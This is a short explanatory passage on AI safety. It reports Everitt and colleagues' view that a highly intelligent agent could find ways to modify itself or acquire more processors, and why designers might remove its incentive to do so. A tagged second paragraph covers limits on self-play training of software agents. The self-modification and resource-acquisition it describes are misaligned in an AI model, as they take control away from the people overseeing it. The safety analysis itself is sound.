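Everitt and colleagues doubt that designers could keep a highly intelligent agent from finding ways to modify itself, so they would rather build one that has no incentive to make harmful changes. They also see drawbacks in penalising all self-modification, since some changes only make the agent's code run faster. An agent without access to its code could still seek more processors, so a designer who wants to remove the fourth condition has to stop the agent from both changing its code and acquiring processors.

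Limiting self-play may not make the agent any less capable. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* recommends basing the challenger's tasks on a large, varied collection of real software and keeping the challenger from drifting far from its original instructions. Its analysis implies that, without these limits, the solver would eventually stop learning anything useful from a sufficiently capable challenger.
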